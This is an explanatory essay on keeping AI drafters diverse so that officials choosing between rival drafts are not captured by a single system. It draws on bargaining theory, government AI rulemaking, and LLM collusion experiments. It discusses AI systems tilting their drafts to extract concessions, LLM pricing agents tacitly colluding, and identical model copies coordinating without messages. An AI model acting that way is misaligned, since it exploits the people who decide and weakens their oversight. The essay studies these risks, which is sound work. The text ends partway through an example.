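# Keeping AI systems diverse so that people can choose between competing drafts

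## What is competitive drafting, and why would anyone protect it?

In competitive drafting, two or more drafters offer rival proposals on the same decision, and the person who decides picks one. Architects compete for commissions this way, and ministries send rival option papers to a cabinet. It has become a question for AI governance because AI systems now write regulations, plans and contracts that people then approve or reject. Whoever writes the only draft has a good deal of power over someone who can only say yes or no. One proposed remedy is to keep several independently developed AI systems in use, so that the person deciding has more than one draft to choose from.

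Suppose an official at a transport regulator receives a draft rule on gas pipelines written by an AI system. The official can sign or refuse it, but has no time to write another. The AI system is the drafter, meaning the person, body or AI system that writes the proposal that someone else decides on. The official is the chooser, who can accept, reject or pick between drafts but does not write them. If the official refuses, the existing rule stays in force. The outcome when the chooser rejects every draft is called the fallback, and it is usually the status quo.

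Suppose the existing rule requires an inspection every ten years. The official wants one every five years, and considers an interval that is too short as bad as one that is too long by the same amount. The AI system, through some quirk of its training, favours inspecting as often as possible, and its draft says every six months. The official signs, because the draft is four and a half years away from what they want and the existing rule is five years away. The draft closes only a tenth of the gap, when a draft at five years would have closed all of it. The system has gained a drafter's rent, which is the advantage a drafter takes for itself by offering the chooser only slightly more than the fallback. It can do this without calculating anything, because a bias towards frequent inspection is enough to produce the same draft. Calculation would only help it find the most extreme version that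 the official would still accept.

Suppose a second AI system, from another company, drafts the same rule. It also favours frequent inspection, but less strongly, and its draft sets the interval at two years. The official picks that draft and ends up three years from the ideal instead of four and a half. If the first company wants officials to adopt its system's drafts, it now has a reason to bring them closer to five years. If both systems had written six months, the official would have gained nothing from the second draft. Much of the theory, including the formal bargaining model, concerns when each of these outcomes occurs.

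### Rejecting and proposing

The official can always reject a draft, but rejection always leads to the fallback, so this power is most useful when the fallback is tolerable. If the old rule had set an interval of seven years instead of ten, the official would have rejected the six-month draft, and the system would have had to offer more than three years to get a signature. The power to propose is different because whoever holds it decides which alternatives to the fallback the official can consider.

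Officials who have the time and expertise can limit the problem by editing the draft or sending it back. But editing a rule well takes much of the knowledge needed to write it, and an official who asks the same system for another version will probably get the same tilt again unless they already know what to ask for.

Fast AI drafting gives staff less chance to gain that knowledge. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that Gregory Zerzan, general counsel of the US Department of Transportation, had told colleagues that getting a draft rule from Gemini, Google's AI model, should take no more than 20 minutes. Writing and revising a complex federal rule can otherwise take months, sometimes years. During that time, staff also find out which alternatives exist and why they dislike them. Someone who receives a finished text after 20 minutes has learned none of this, and still needs as long as before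 to read it carefully. The department also had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers. Under those conditions, control over what is proposed shifts from staff to the AI model without anyone deciding that it should.

AI can speed up some of the reading too. In *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, Lee (2026) reported that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to judge whether public comments support or oppose a proposed rule, and that the Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments by category and sentiment. This may save officials a lot of work, but it also puts an AI system between them and the people most likely to point out problems with the draft.

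The same arithmetic also favours competition, though. If one draft takes 20 minutes, a rival draft from another company's model takes about 20 more. Paying staff to write a complete second rule just for comparison would rarely have been affordable. Reading both drafts and judging which is better still takes a lot of work.

### Governments that draft with AI

The Transportation Department's plan is the best-documented American case. ProPublica reported that more than 100 employees attended a demonstration in December 2025, where the presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. The presenter entered a topic from the audience, and the model produced what looked like a Notice of Proposed Rulemaking, the public filing that announces a planned rule. One employee recalled that it lacked the actual text that goes into the Code of Federal Regulations. Zerzan, whose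 standard of quality was "good enough", wanted rules to go from idea to complete draft in 30 days, ready for review by the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs.

Gemini is the only model named in the reporting. The department's own staff would review the drafts, followed by the White House office. One staff member summed up their future job as proofreading. The plan's progress is less certain. One employee who had been briefed on the matter said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished at the time. Two administration technology officials doubted the department's claim to be leading a wider federal effort, and one called it marketing.

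A second American case concerns the power to reject. In summer 2025 the Department of Housing and Urban Development received a presentation on SweetREX, a tool that an economics undergraduate created and that runs mainly on Gemini. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA*, the Department of Government Efficiency, then the administration's cost-cutting team, used it to review more than a thousand sections of the housing department's regulations. The team also reportedly used it to write every deregulation at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Staff reviewed the results, but a rule presumed the tool's recommendations correct and required employees to justify any disagreement in writing. The center is an advocacy group that opposes this deregulation, so its account calls for some caution. If the account is accurate, refusing a draft took more work than accepting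 it, and these reviewers were worse off than the official in the pipeline example.

More such tools are coming. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) mentions one at the Treasury that can identify regulations to repeal and draft regulatory documents.

The United Arab Emirates has the more ambitious plan. In April 2025, its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to run a system that connects the country's laws with court rulings and public services and regularly suggests amendments. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* says the aim is to speed up lawmaking, including drafting, by up to 70%. In November 2026, *مريم الحمادي*, a report in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan, described the system as still in development, with the government hoping to open it to federal and local bodies, legislators and legal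 specialists in 2027. The system is meant to find gaps in the law and propose drafts for specialists to review.

The government has not said how many models the system will use. A Financial Times article from April 2025, reposted in LCRS Politica's *UAE set to use AI to write laws in world first*, reported that it was unclear which AI system the country would choose and cited experts who thought it might have to combine several. Combining models is different from having them compete, because the reviewer still sees only one draft if three models feed one pipeline.

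Emirati officials have responded to worries about AI-assisted lawmaking by promising human control. In January 2026, the government launched a white paper with the AI company Presight and the consultancy PwC. The paper casts AI as an assistant and keeps humans as the decision-makers at every critical point, according to UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026). That month, Maryam Al Hammadi, the minister who heads the cabinet's secretariat, said that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human", according to UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026). These promises mostly protect the power to reject what the AI drafts. But Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime* notes that the AI would also draft within parameters that humans set. Officials who set the parameters beforehand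 keep some of the power to propose, and tighter parameters leave them more of it.

There are probably more cases than anyone can count. Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law, argues that American agencies use AI to write regulations without acknowledging it for any specific rule, and that readers may not notice (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). For most rules, then, outsiders cannot find out whether an AI system wrote the text, let alone whether the official saw a second draft.

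Commentators disagree about how much this matters. A Tech Policy Press commentary on the Transportation Department's plan argued that the models would make the decisions and humans would be left to monitor them. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea* approves of AI that helps people write law, but says that Rosário, the politician behind an earlier Brazilian bill, should have disclosed before the vote that AI had written the text. Both allow AI to help with the writing, but they disagree about whether the person who signs still had a real choice.

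### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and co-authors, 2025) describes where such a drift could lead, even if no AI system seizes power. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and spend money, and partly because these institutions run on human labour. A government that needs officials, soldiers and taxpayers has to take some account of what they want. As AI takes over the work, that dependence weakens, and so does the pressure to serve people. The losses also reinforce each other, since companies that no longer need workers can spend their wealth on shaping the law, which may then favour them further. The paper argues that people could permanently lose their influence without anyone making a decision that looks like surrender. This is an argument about incentives. It does not measure how far the process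 has gone, and it relies heavily on the assumption that votes and laws cannot make up for the lost dependence on human work. AI drafting would be a small example of the pattern, because officials would still sign the documents while fewer and fewer people could have written anything else.

### Rival advocates

American presidents faced a version of the drafting problem long before AI, with government departments as their drafters. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, George (1972) proposed that a president should hear several advocates with comparable resources. He gave the president three duties: to make sure that advocates cover the range of interesting options on an issue, to even out or compensate for disparities in the resources they need, and to catch malfunctions in the process before they damage the choice.

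George wanted a managed contest between departments, halfway between central control and open bargaining. In open bargaining, the outcome follows bargaining power, which may have little to do with how much a department knows. It depends partly on access to the president, responsibility for carrying out the policy, and allies in Congress or the press. For AI drafters, this suggests that having several models on the market may not be enough, and that someone has to make sure the weaker models' drafts are considered fairly.

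George's notes include an example of an option failing to reach the person who had to choose. By the political scientist I. M. Destler's account, only the Army really wanted to keep biological weapons, yet the question did not come before the president, because neither the Secretary of State nor the Secretary of Defense would accept the political consequences of recommending a change. The president's power to reject drafts could not have helped, because he had no draft proposing a change. President Nixon renounced the weapons after the White House had begun to order formal policy studies from the departments, and Destler gives those studies much of the credit.

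George also acknowledged that debate takes time. An earlier writer, Roger Hilsman, had made it a condition that circumstances "make no demand for speed", and George accepted that crises strain multiple advocacy just when a president most needs it. Conflict can also stop a group from agreeing on anything. Joseph Bower had raised this problem in a study of 58 simulated budget committees, each with three business students. George pointed out that these committees had no leader and had to decide by unanimity or majority. A chief who listens and then decides alone might keep the benefits of conflict without the deadlock.

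An easier alternative is to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option. George was not impressed by this, and cited an account of how the dissenters on Vietnam policy became domesticated. A later reassessment, *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, however, found that devil's advocates were some help against conformity, despite serious difficulties in using them. The closest modern equivalent is asking an AI system to criticise its own draft. This takes almost no effort, but the same training shapes both the draft and the criticism.

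Destler (1972), in *Comment*, replied to George with two further objections. First, George had carefully defined the role of the official who would manage the debate, but had paid very little attention to where that official would get the leverage to do it. Second, a president who chooses between pieces of advice also chooses between advisers, so he will hesitate to overrule a cabinet member whose prestige is at stake. The second objection is much weaker for AI drafters, because an official can discard a model's draft without humiliating a colleague. The first still applies, because somebody has to insist on a second draft when a single supplier is cheaper and the deadline is 30 days away, so competitive drafting may need protection.

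Three proposals aim to keep AI systems diverse. The first is separate training pipelines, in which developers would build models using different data and training methods so that the models are less likely to share faults. The second is public or national models, which would add systems that public bodies fund or that a state can run without foreign permission. The third is multi-vendor procurement, in which governments and other large buyers would keep more than one supplier in business so that competing drafts remain available.

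## When does a second drafter help the person who chooses?

A second drafter helps if the chooser gets a better outcome than a lone drafter would have offered. Whether it helps depends much more on which way the drafters lean than on how many there are. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) provides the standard model. The model describes budget referendums, where officials propose a level of spending and voters can only accept it or get the fallback.

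Suppose every possible rule is a point on a line, with the chooser's ideal at 0 and the fallback at −10. The chooser cares only about distance from 0, so a rule at 3 is as good as one at −3, and any rule between −10 and 10 is at least as good as the fallback. A lone drafter whose ideal is 12 writes 10, because the chooser would refuse 12. (By convention, an indifferent chooser accepts. Otherwise, the drafter could write 9.99.) The rule moves twenty units toward the drafter's ideal, and the chooser is no better off than with the fallback.

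As in the pipeline example, the drafter can get less when the fallback is better. If the fallback were −4, the drafter could get no more than 4. And a lone drafter whose ideal is 3 would write 3, which would suit the chooser quite well. A lone drafter is a serious problem only when the fallback is bad and the drafter's ideal is far from the chooser's.

### Adding a rival

Now suppose a second drafter writes at the same time. The chooser sees both drafts and takes the one closer to 0. Assume each drafter cares only about which rule ends up in force, and neither concedes more than it has to.

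If the rival's ideal is also 12, both write 10 and nothing changes. Either could win by writing 9, but it would then get a rule it likes less than 10. A hundred more drafters with the same ideal would make no difference.

A rival whose ideal is 6 writes 6, and the chooser takes that draft. The original drafter could win only by writing something closer to 0, which it would like even less. The chooser is 4 units better off than with the original drafter alone. But a lone drafter with an ideal of 6 would also have written 6, so the gain comes from the rival being less biased, not from competition.

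Adding a rival whose ideal is −8 makes 0, the chooser's ideal, the only stable outcome, even though both drafters are badly biased. Working alone, the rival would write −8 and leave the chooser only 2 units better off than the fallback. But the chooser prefers −8 to the original drafter's 10, so the original drafter would do better with 7. The rival would then do better with −6, and the original drafter could beat that with 5. The drafters don't actually go through these steps, because they write at the same time. But whenever the outcome is anything other than 0, one of them could have got a rule it prefers by moving closer to the chooser.

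So the chooser needs drafters on both sides of their own ideal. If that ideal is 0, ideals of 12 and −8 average to it when weighted two parts to three, but no weighting of 12 and 6 does. The market alignment condition extends this idea to goals that do not fit on a line.

### What the model assumes

Rosenthal (2012) wrote in *The Setter Model* that the original model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. Any prediction needs assumptions about what the drafter and the voters want, the rules of the process, how far ahead voters look and who knows what. The version with two drafters needs several more, and some of them are doubtful for AI systems.

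The drafters above care about the rule, not about whose draft wins. A company that earns money only when officials adopt its system's drafts needs to win. Two such companies would undercut each other until they reached 0, even if their systems had identical biases, much as two shops selling the same product cut prices. Commercial rivalry could therefore help the chooser where a difference in bias alone would not.

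A model with a fixed tilt may not adjust its drafts to a rival's. If one system always writes 10 and another always writes −8, an official who wants 0 takes −8 and gains 2 units, instead of the 10 they would gain if competition moved the drafts to 0. An official who only buys a second subscription gets the smaller gain. The larger gain requires competition to affect how the models draft. For example, a company might retrain its model on which drafts officials accept, or tell it in the prompt that a rival is writing too.

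The official also has to receive both drafts together. Suppose the official must accept or refuse the first draft before the second drafter starts. Refusing leads to the rival's −8, which is 8 units from the ideal, so the first drafter can write 8 and the official will still sign it. If the same two drafters had submitted together, the result would have been 0. Offers must be binding as well. Otherwise, the winner can offer 0 and change the text back to 10 after the rival has gone.

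Someone also has to pass both drafts on to the official. Čopič and Katz (2012), in *Auctioning off the Agenda*, model a legislature with too little time for every bill, where committees compete for a few slots and one agenda setter fills them. In their simplest example, a defence committee wants an invasion and a health committee wants to fund care for the poor, but only one proposal can go ahead. The agenda setter prefers to do nothing, so nothing happens. If the slot had been filled at random, one of the two proposals would have gone through. Competition moves the outcome towards what the person choosing between the drafts wants, so it helps the official only if the official is the one choosing. Čopič and Katz note that selecting the agenda setter may create a new problem of the same kind. An assistant or a program that reduces five AI drafts to one before the official sees them would be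 acting as the agenda setter.

### Drafts of different quality

Real drafts also differ in quality. Some are cheaper to run, easier to enforce or less likely to fail in court, and everyone involved values that. Let a draft be worth its quality minus its distance from the chooser's ideal, and the fallback be worth 0.

A lone drafter with a quality of 10 and a distant ideal can take position 10. Its draft is then worth 10 − 10 = 0 to the chooser, who accepts it. The drafter has used the whole benefit of its quality to move the draft toward its own ideal. Suppose a rival enters with a quality of 4 and the same ideal as the chooser. The rival's draft is worth 4, so the stronger drafter has to offer at least 4 as well, and it moves to position 6. The chooser still adopts the stronger draft, but is 4 units better off because the rival's draft was available.

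In this example, the chooser's gain always equals the quality of the weaker drafter. If the rival improves from 4 to 9, the stronger drafter has to retreat to position 1. But if the stronger drafter improves from 10 to 20 and the rival stays at 4, the stronger drafter moves out to 16 and the chooser still gains 4. For an official who cannot write drafts, improvements in the best AI system may therefore bring no benefit unless the runner-up improves too. Adoption records are also a bad guide to a supplier's value. If a purchasing office cancelled the rival because its drafts never won, the outcome would return to position 10.

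In that example, the rival could produce quality without effort. In *Competitive Policy Development*, Hirsch and Shotts (2015) assume that drafters must work to produce quality, and that work on one draft cannot improve a different one. Designing a good school voucher scheme, for instance, does little to improve public schools. The chooser is formally free to adopt any position, but benefits from a drafter's work only by adopting that drafter's version. This gives the drafter informal agenda power, because the chooser will accept some tilt toward the drafter's preferences to get the quality.

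*Competitive Policy Entrepreneurship* (Hirsch and Shotts, 2013), an earlier version, sets out the mathematics. Someone whose ideal is x values a draft at position y with quality q at q − (x − y)². The chooser's ideal is again 0. Each unit of quality costs the developer α, which is more than 1, so a developer never invests for quality alone. A lone developer supplies just enough quality to make the chooser indifferent, so q = y², and its best position is x/α. If its ideal is 6 and α is 2, it writes a draft at position 3 with quality 9, which the chooser values at 9 − 3² = 0.

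Suppose there is now a second developer at −6 with the same cost. Both invest before the chooser decides, and the loser's work is wasted. If either developer's draft were predictable, the other could beat it with a slightly better one, so each varies its draft at random. One developer's positions are spread evenly between 0 and 3, and the other's between 0 and −3. By Hirsch and Shotts's formula, the chooser gains about 12.6 on average, compared with nothing from the lone developer.

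If the developers' ideals are 3 and −3 instead, the chooser's average gain falls to about 3.1. The gain grows with the square of the distance, so the chooser gains more when the developers are more extreme. More extreme developers care more about the policy's final position, so they invest more in quality, and competition stops them from keeping all of the benefit. In the symmetric case, the chooser always picks the more extreme of the two drafts, because its extra quality more than makes up for its position.

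A developer who agrees with the chooser is no help in this model. It can get its preferred position without doing any work, and improving quality would take more effort than it is worth to the developer, so it stays out of the contest. But in the fixed-quality example, a rival at the chooser's own ideal was very useful, because it didn't have to work for its quality. AI drafting probably falls in between. Companies have paid for most of a general model's ability before anyone asks it for a rule on gas pipelines, which resembles fixed quality. Checking the rule against accident data and case law takes further work on that draft, though, and a neutral drafter may need someone else to fund it.

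A rival can push a strong developer to offer a better draft even if the rival rarely submits one. When one developer finds drafting very easy or holds very extreme views, the other usually sits out. The chooser still does better than under a monopoly, because the rival would submit its own draft if the strong developer's were no better than the fallback. But if the imbalance comes from the rival, the chooser's gain shrinks to nothing as the rival finds drafting very hard or its views become very mild. Counting the drafts an official receives cannot distinguish these two situations.

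### Remedies for a drafting monopoly

In a related paper, *Policy-Development Monopolies*, Hirsch and Shotts examine three remedies for a chooser when only one agency or interest group is able to write good proposals. The chooser can build the capacity to develop policy in-house, delegate the decision to someone whose preferences counterbalance the monopolist's, or encourage developers with different views to compete. All three work by threatening the monopolist with a worse outcome if its draft does little for the chooser.

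A chooser's own drafting team works like the rival of quality 4. It can force the monopolist to make concessions even if it is clearly worse at drafting, which is one argument for public models.

On the original line, suppose the official, whose ideal is 0, hands the power to sign to a colleague whose ideal is −3. The fallback at −10 is 7 units from that colleague's ideal, so the colleague refuses anything above 4, and the lone drafter has to write 4 instead of 10. A colleague at −5 would refuse anything above 0, so the drafter would write the official's ideal. A colleague at −8 is too far from the official, because the drafter can then get only −6. A colleague at −10 already has what they want and refuses every change. The official does best with a delegate halfway between the fallback and the official's own ideal, and needs to know roughly where both are.

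Hirsch and Shotts (2015), in *Veto Players and Policy Entrepreneurship*, find something similar when the chooser keeps the decision but someone else can block it. A veto player can help only if their preferences counterbalance those of a potential developer. There must also be a skilled developer who badly wants change, because such a developer will moderate or improve the draft to get it through. If everyone is fairly content with the status quo and nobody is good at drafting, the veto causes gridlock.

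*Ken Shotts* (MacBride, 2014) describes how Hirsch and Shotts apply the idea to financial regulation. Many people think that regulators should come from the industry because insiders understand it. In their model a sceptical overseer does better, and Hirsch and Shotts see "no public-policy justification for creating a pro-industry agency". MacBride also gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy's military chiefs advised him to bomb and invade, but he had his own committee develop policy and asked his brother and the defence secretary for competing advice. He ended up combining a blockade with diplomacy. The story fits the model well, but it was chosen after the fact as an illustration, so it doesn't test the model.

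### Asking the same drafter for more

An official with a single supplier might ask it for several drafts. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) studies when this works. In the paper, the person choosing may be unable to judge a draft, and so has to guess its value from the fact that the drafter picked it.

In their main example, the drafter privately knows several workable policies. Each is worth some amount x to the drafter and 2 − x to the chooser, and x averages 1, so a policy picked at random would be good for both on average. But the drafter picks the one with the highest x. With three policies, the highest x averages 1.83, so a chooser who cannot judge the draft should still say yes. With four, it averages 2.08, and the same chooser should refuse. If the drafter has to offer two policies in no particular order, the chooser picks one blindly. This lowers the average x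 of the chosen policy, so the chooser should still say yes when the drafter knows up to six policies.

When there are more policies, requiring a second draft can make the chooser less likely to accept one. Suppose there are eight policies and a one-in-four chance that the chooser can judge the drafts. A drafter who submits a single draft offers something good for both sides about 84% of the time, but the chooser is justifiably suspicious and accepts only 34% of the time. Requiring two drafts lowers acceptance to about a quarter, because the drafter can include a fair draft for a chooser who can judge and a selfish one for a chooser who cannot, and a chooser who cannot judge does best to refuse both. The chooser is still better off on average than with a single draft, because one who can judge has more to pick from. When there are a great many workable policies, a chooser who cannot judge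 will accept a draft only if the drafts cover at least 37% of those policies.

AI drafting makes that hard to achieve. A system that can find a hundred workable versions of a rule would have to submit 37 of them. In another example in the paper, a drafter who finds options twice as fast leaves both sides worse off, because the chooser trusts the drafter's selection less. Both sides do benefit, up to a point, when the chooser can judge drafts more often. A rival drafter might help with this by pointing out flaws in the other draft, which one system submitting several drafts is less likely to do.

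A lone drafter can also gain power by making one proposal after another. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) show in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* that a single agenda setter who does this can get its favourite outcome in every equilibrium, even if the voters foresee everything that will happen.

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022, working version) gives an example with four policies, w, x, y and z. The setter likes w best, then x, then y, and the fallback is z. Three voters decide by majority. A majority prefers y to z, another prefers x to y, and another prefers w to x, but all three voters prefer z to w. Over three rounds the setter proposes y, then x, then w, and each proposal passes.

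Working backwards from the last round shows why. In that round, the setter proposes its favourite among the policies that would pass. If y is in force by then, the setter gets x, and if x is in force, it gets w. So in the second round, with y in force, approving x leads to w, while rejecting it leads to x. A majority prefers w to x, so the proposal passes. The same reasoning applies to the first round, where approving y also leads to w and rejecting it leads to x. The voters are not fooled at any stage, but they never get to choose between w and the fallback, which they all prefer to w.

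The result requires a group decision in which no single member can block a proposal, and enough rounds before a deadline that everyone knows. The policy must also have enough dimensions, and in the standard spatial model three or more are almost always enough. Adding money transfers also works, and three rounds are then enough under any rule that requires no more than a two-thirds majority. The result generally fails when the policy has only one dimension. It also does not apply to a single official who can refuse proposals, because that official can always keep the fallback. The groups at risk are boards, councils and legislatures that let one AI system revise a multi-issue package between votes. They could protect themselves by voting on issues separately or by leaving the end date open, since the agenda setter loses much of its power when members can always reconsider.

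### The right to amend

If the official may edit a draft freely and knows how, the official will move it from 10 to 0 on the line, and the drafter will lose the advantage. Political scientists call this freedom to edit an open rule. Under a closed rule, the official can only accept or reject the draft as written.

An open rule can also leave the chooser without a draft. Under a closed rule, a lone drafter whose ideal is −8 writes −8, and the chooser gains 2 units. Under an open rule, the drafter expects the chooser to change −8 to 0, which it likes less than the fallback at −10. It therefore submits nothing, and the chooser gets the fallback. An AI system that drafts whatever officials ask for cannot withhold a draft in this way, but an agency or company that decides which drafts to submit can.

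Officials who lack the time to edit a draft can give someone else the right to amend it. Krehbiel, Meirowitz and Wiseman (2015) build a model of lawmaking in which the minority party has a guaranteed right to amend the majority's proposal, which makes it a second drafter. On the line, the effect depends on who holds the right. If the original drafter's ideal is 12 and the amender's is −8, the amender can answer any draft above 0 with one slightly closer to the chooser on the other side. The original drafter expects this and writes 0. An amender whose ideal is 6 would change 10 to 6, and one whose ideal is also 12 would change nothing. An amendment right therefore gives the chooser about as much as a rival draft would, and it may take less work, since the amender starts from a finished text. Having a second AI system revise the first one's draft could work the same way, provided that the official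 sees both versions.

### When rivals stop competing

The discussion so far has assumed that each contest happens only once. But the same few AI systems might draft hundreds of rules for the same agencies, which would give their makers time to learn that competing is expensive. That could lead to tacit collusion, in which rivals hold back without agreeing to, because each expects the others to retaliate if it competes.

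Take n companies that want officials to adopt their drafts, and suppose that all their systems write 10. The official picks one at random, so each company can expect 1/n of the rent, R, in every round. A company whose system writes 9.99 instead wins the whole rent once. After that, everyone competes, all drafts move to 0 and there is no more rent to share. Let δ be the value of a gain in the next round relative to the same gain now. It is close to 1 for a patient company that expects many more rounds. Holding back for ever is worth

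R/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = R / (n(1 − δ)).

Undercutting is worth R. Holding back is at least as good when R / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ R, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

For two companies the threshold is 0.5, and for five it is 0.8. More rivals make collusion harder, though companies that compete every few weeks can easily meet a threshold of 0.8. Secrecy helps more. If two companies need two rounds to notice undercutting, the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. An agency could make collusion harder by keeping losing drafts confidential for a while, though this would reduce public scrutiny. The formula shows only when collusion can last, and competing in every round remains an equilibrium at any value of δ.

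Drafters with opposed goals have less reason to collude. Suppose their ideals are 12 and −8 and they care only about the rule. If the rule falls anywhere between those ideals, its distances from the two add up to 20, so one drafter's gain is the other's loss and no truce can benefit both. This changes when drafting takes a lot of effort. In the Hirsch and Shotts example with ideals of 6 and −6, each developer ends up about 10 units worse off than if neither could develop anything, so both would welcome a truce.

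Pricing experiments suggest that language models can reach such truces. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents built on GPT-4 repeatedly set prices against each other in a simulated market. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion, and the agents could not exchange messages, but prices still settled above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high prices went, and the agents' written plans showed a concern to avoid price wars. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Kushal Agrawal and colleagues found that sellers colluded more when they could message each other, and that the tendency to collude varied between models.

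Collusion should be harder to sustain in drafting than in pricing, though these experiments did not test drafting. A price is a single number that a rival can see and match at once, whereas a draft rule runs to many pages, which makes it much harder to tell whether a competitor has made a concession or by how much.

Copies of one model may not need memory of past rounds or a threat of retaliation to converge. If they share a tilt, they will all write something near 10, because the same training produces much the same draft. In *LLM Collusion* (2026), Shengyu Cao and Ming Hu analyse a market in which two sellers take pricing advice from the same model. They show that a shared tilt towards high prices can persist through retraining if the model's advice follows that tilt closely enough.

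Copies that do reason strategically may still both write 10. The case for undercutting assumes that one drafter can write 9.99 while the other stays at 10. A copy that knows its rival is also a copy has reason to expect that if it undercuts, the rival will too, by the same reasoning. It is then choosing between both writing 10 and sharing the rent, or both undercutting and losing it. Sharing is better even if the contest happens only once, so the threshold for δ no longer matters, and an investigator would find no messages between the copies. An agency that buys the same model from five resellers would count five drafters and expect a threshold of 0.8, although for this purpose it has only one drafter.

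## How different do the drafters have to be?

When drafts differ only along a line, the chooser needs drafters on both sides of their own ideal. A real rule varies in many ways at once, including its cost, its penalties and its exemptions, so this condition has to be made more general. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows that several badly aligned AI models can serve a user about as well as one perfectly aligned model would, as long as some weighted mix of the models' goals comes close to the user's own, even if no single model's goals do.

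The models' user is free to take any action but has less information than the models about which is best. This fits drafting if an official could legally sign any text but can't tell which would work, so that the drafter's power comes from information the official lacks.

A lone adviser can use that power to leave the user no better off than without advice. Suppose 30% of pipelines are corroded, an official wants to classify each one correctly, and an AI system wants the official to say "corroded" as often as possible. Without advice, the official says "sound" every time and is right 70% of the time. The system reports corrosion in every corroded pipeline and in three sevenths of the sound ones. A report of corrosion is then right half the time, so the official may as well act on it. The official is still right 70% of the time, about the 30% of pipelines that are corroded and the 40% that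 the system reports as sound. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) prove that the user also gains nothing across any number of such questions if the answers are independent of each other. If the answers are related, the user may gain something, but never more than half of what they would have had without advice.

### The market alignment condition

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AI models that drug companies have built or sponsored. Each model favors better treatment, but also favors its sponsor's drug. Suppose there are three companies with one drug each, and each model's goal is the patient's benefit plus 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. No doctor should trust any of these models alone, because each would recommend its sponsor's drug even if another drug would benefit the patient by 0.25 more. But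 the average of the three goals is the patient's benefit plus 0.1, whichever drug the doctor picks. Adding the same 0.1 for every drug doesn't change their order, so the average ranks the drugs as the doctor would.

In general, let u(a, y) be what the user gets from action a when the state of the world is y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be what provider i gets. All of these lie between 0 and 1. The market alignment condition holds with error ε if there are weights w₁ to w_k, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state

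|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

In the doctor's case, c is −0.1 and ε is 0. If everyone's loss is the squared distance from their ideal, the drafters with ideals of 12 and −8 also meet the condition exactly, since ⅖(x − 12)² + ⅗(x + 8)² = x² + 96.

The weights have to exist, but nobody needs to know them. Adding a provider can never make the best ε worse, because the new provider can get a weight of zero, but losing one can make it much worse. If one of the three drug companies withdraws its model while its drug stays on sale, the best mix of the other two adds 0.15 for their own drugs and nothing for the third, so ε rises from 0 to 0.075.

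### The guarantee and its proof

The result with the fewest assumptions concerns a user who picks a single provider. Each provider first commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its model will respond to anything the user might write. The user then works out which model would serve them best on average, consults only that one and acts. Every provider cares about what the user does, whether or not the user picked its model.

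Let V* be what the user would get on average from a perfectly aligned model, and V what they get on average in equilibrium, where no provider could do better by changing only its own rule. The theorem is that V is at least V* − 2ε in every equilibrium. The proof starts by supposing that V is lower than that.

1. Any provider could replace its rule with the one a perfectly aligned model would use. The user would then pick that provider, because V* is more than any model currently offers. The outcome would be the same whichever provider made the change.
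2. In equilibrium, no provider gains by doing this. Each provider's goal is therefore no better met under the aligned outcome than under the current one.
3. The same must be true of any weighted mix of their goals, including the one in the market alignment condition.
4. That mix, plus c, is always within ε of the user's own utility. It is therefore at least V* − ε under the aligned outcome and at most V + ε under the current one. So V* − ε ≤ V + ε, which means that V is at least V* − 2ε after all.

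If the user is badly served, honest advice would better serve the mix of providers' goals, so it must better serve at least one provider's goal, and that provider would offer it. Collina and colleagues note that the proof uses the condition only for outcomes that could occur in equilibrium or under the aligned rule, so disagreements about actions nobody would take don't affect the result.

The same bound holds for a user who consults every model before acting, if a perfectly aligned model could tell them exactly which action is best. A third theorem replaces "exactly" with "approximately", but its bound is very loose. With two possible actions, a 5% chance that the conversation fails to converge and an estimation error of 0.1, the formula requires about 120 trillion rounds of conversation. Real conversations may settle much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

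### Providers that ignore each other

The proof relies on providers responding to what their rivals offer. Collina and colleagues use a courtroom example to show that the user can't get the same benefit just by collecting advice from models with different biases.

A judge faces a defendant who is guilty with probability ⅔, and receives a payoff of 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor receives 2 if a guilty person is convicted, 1 if an innocent person is convicted, and 0 for any acquittal. The defence lawyer receives 2 if an innocent person is acquitted, 1 if a guilty person is acquitted, and 0 for any conviction. The two lawyers' payoffs add up to the judge's, so the market alignment condition holds with no error.

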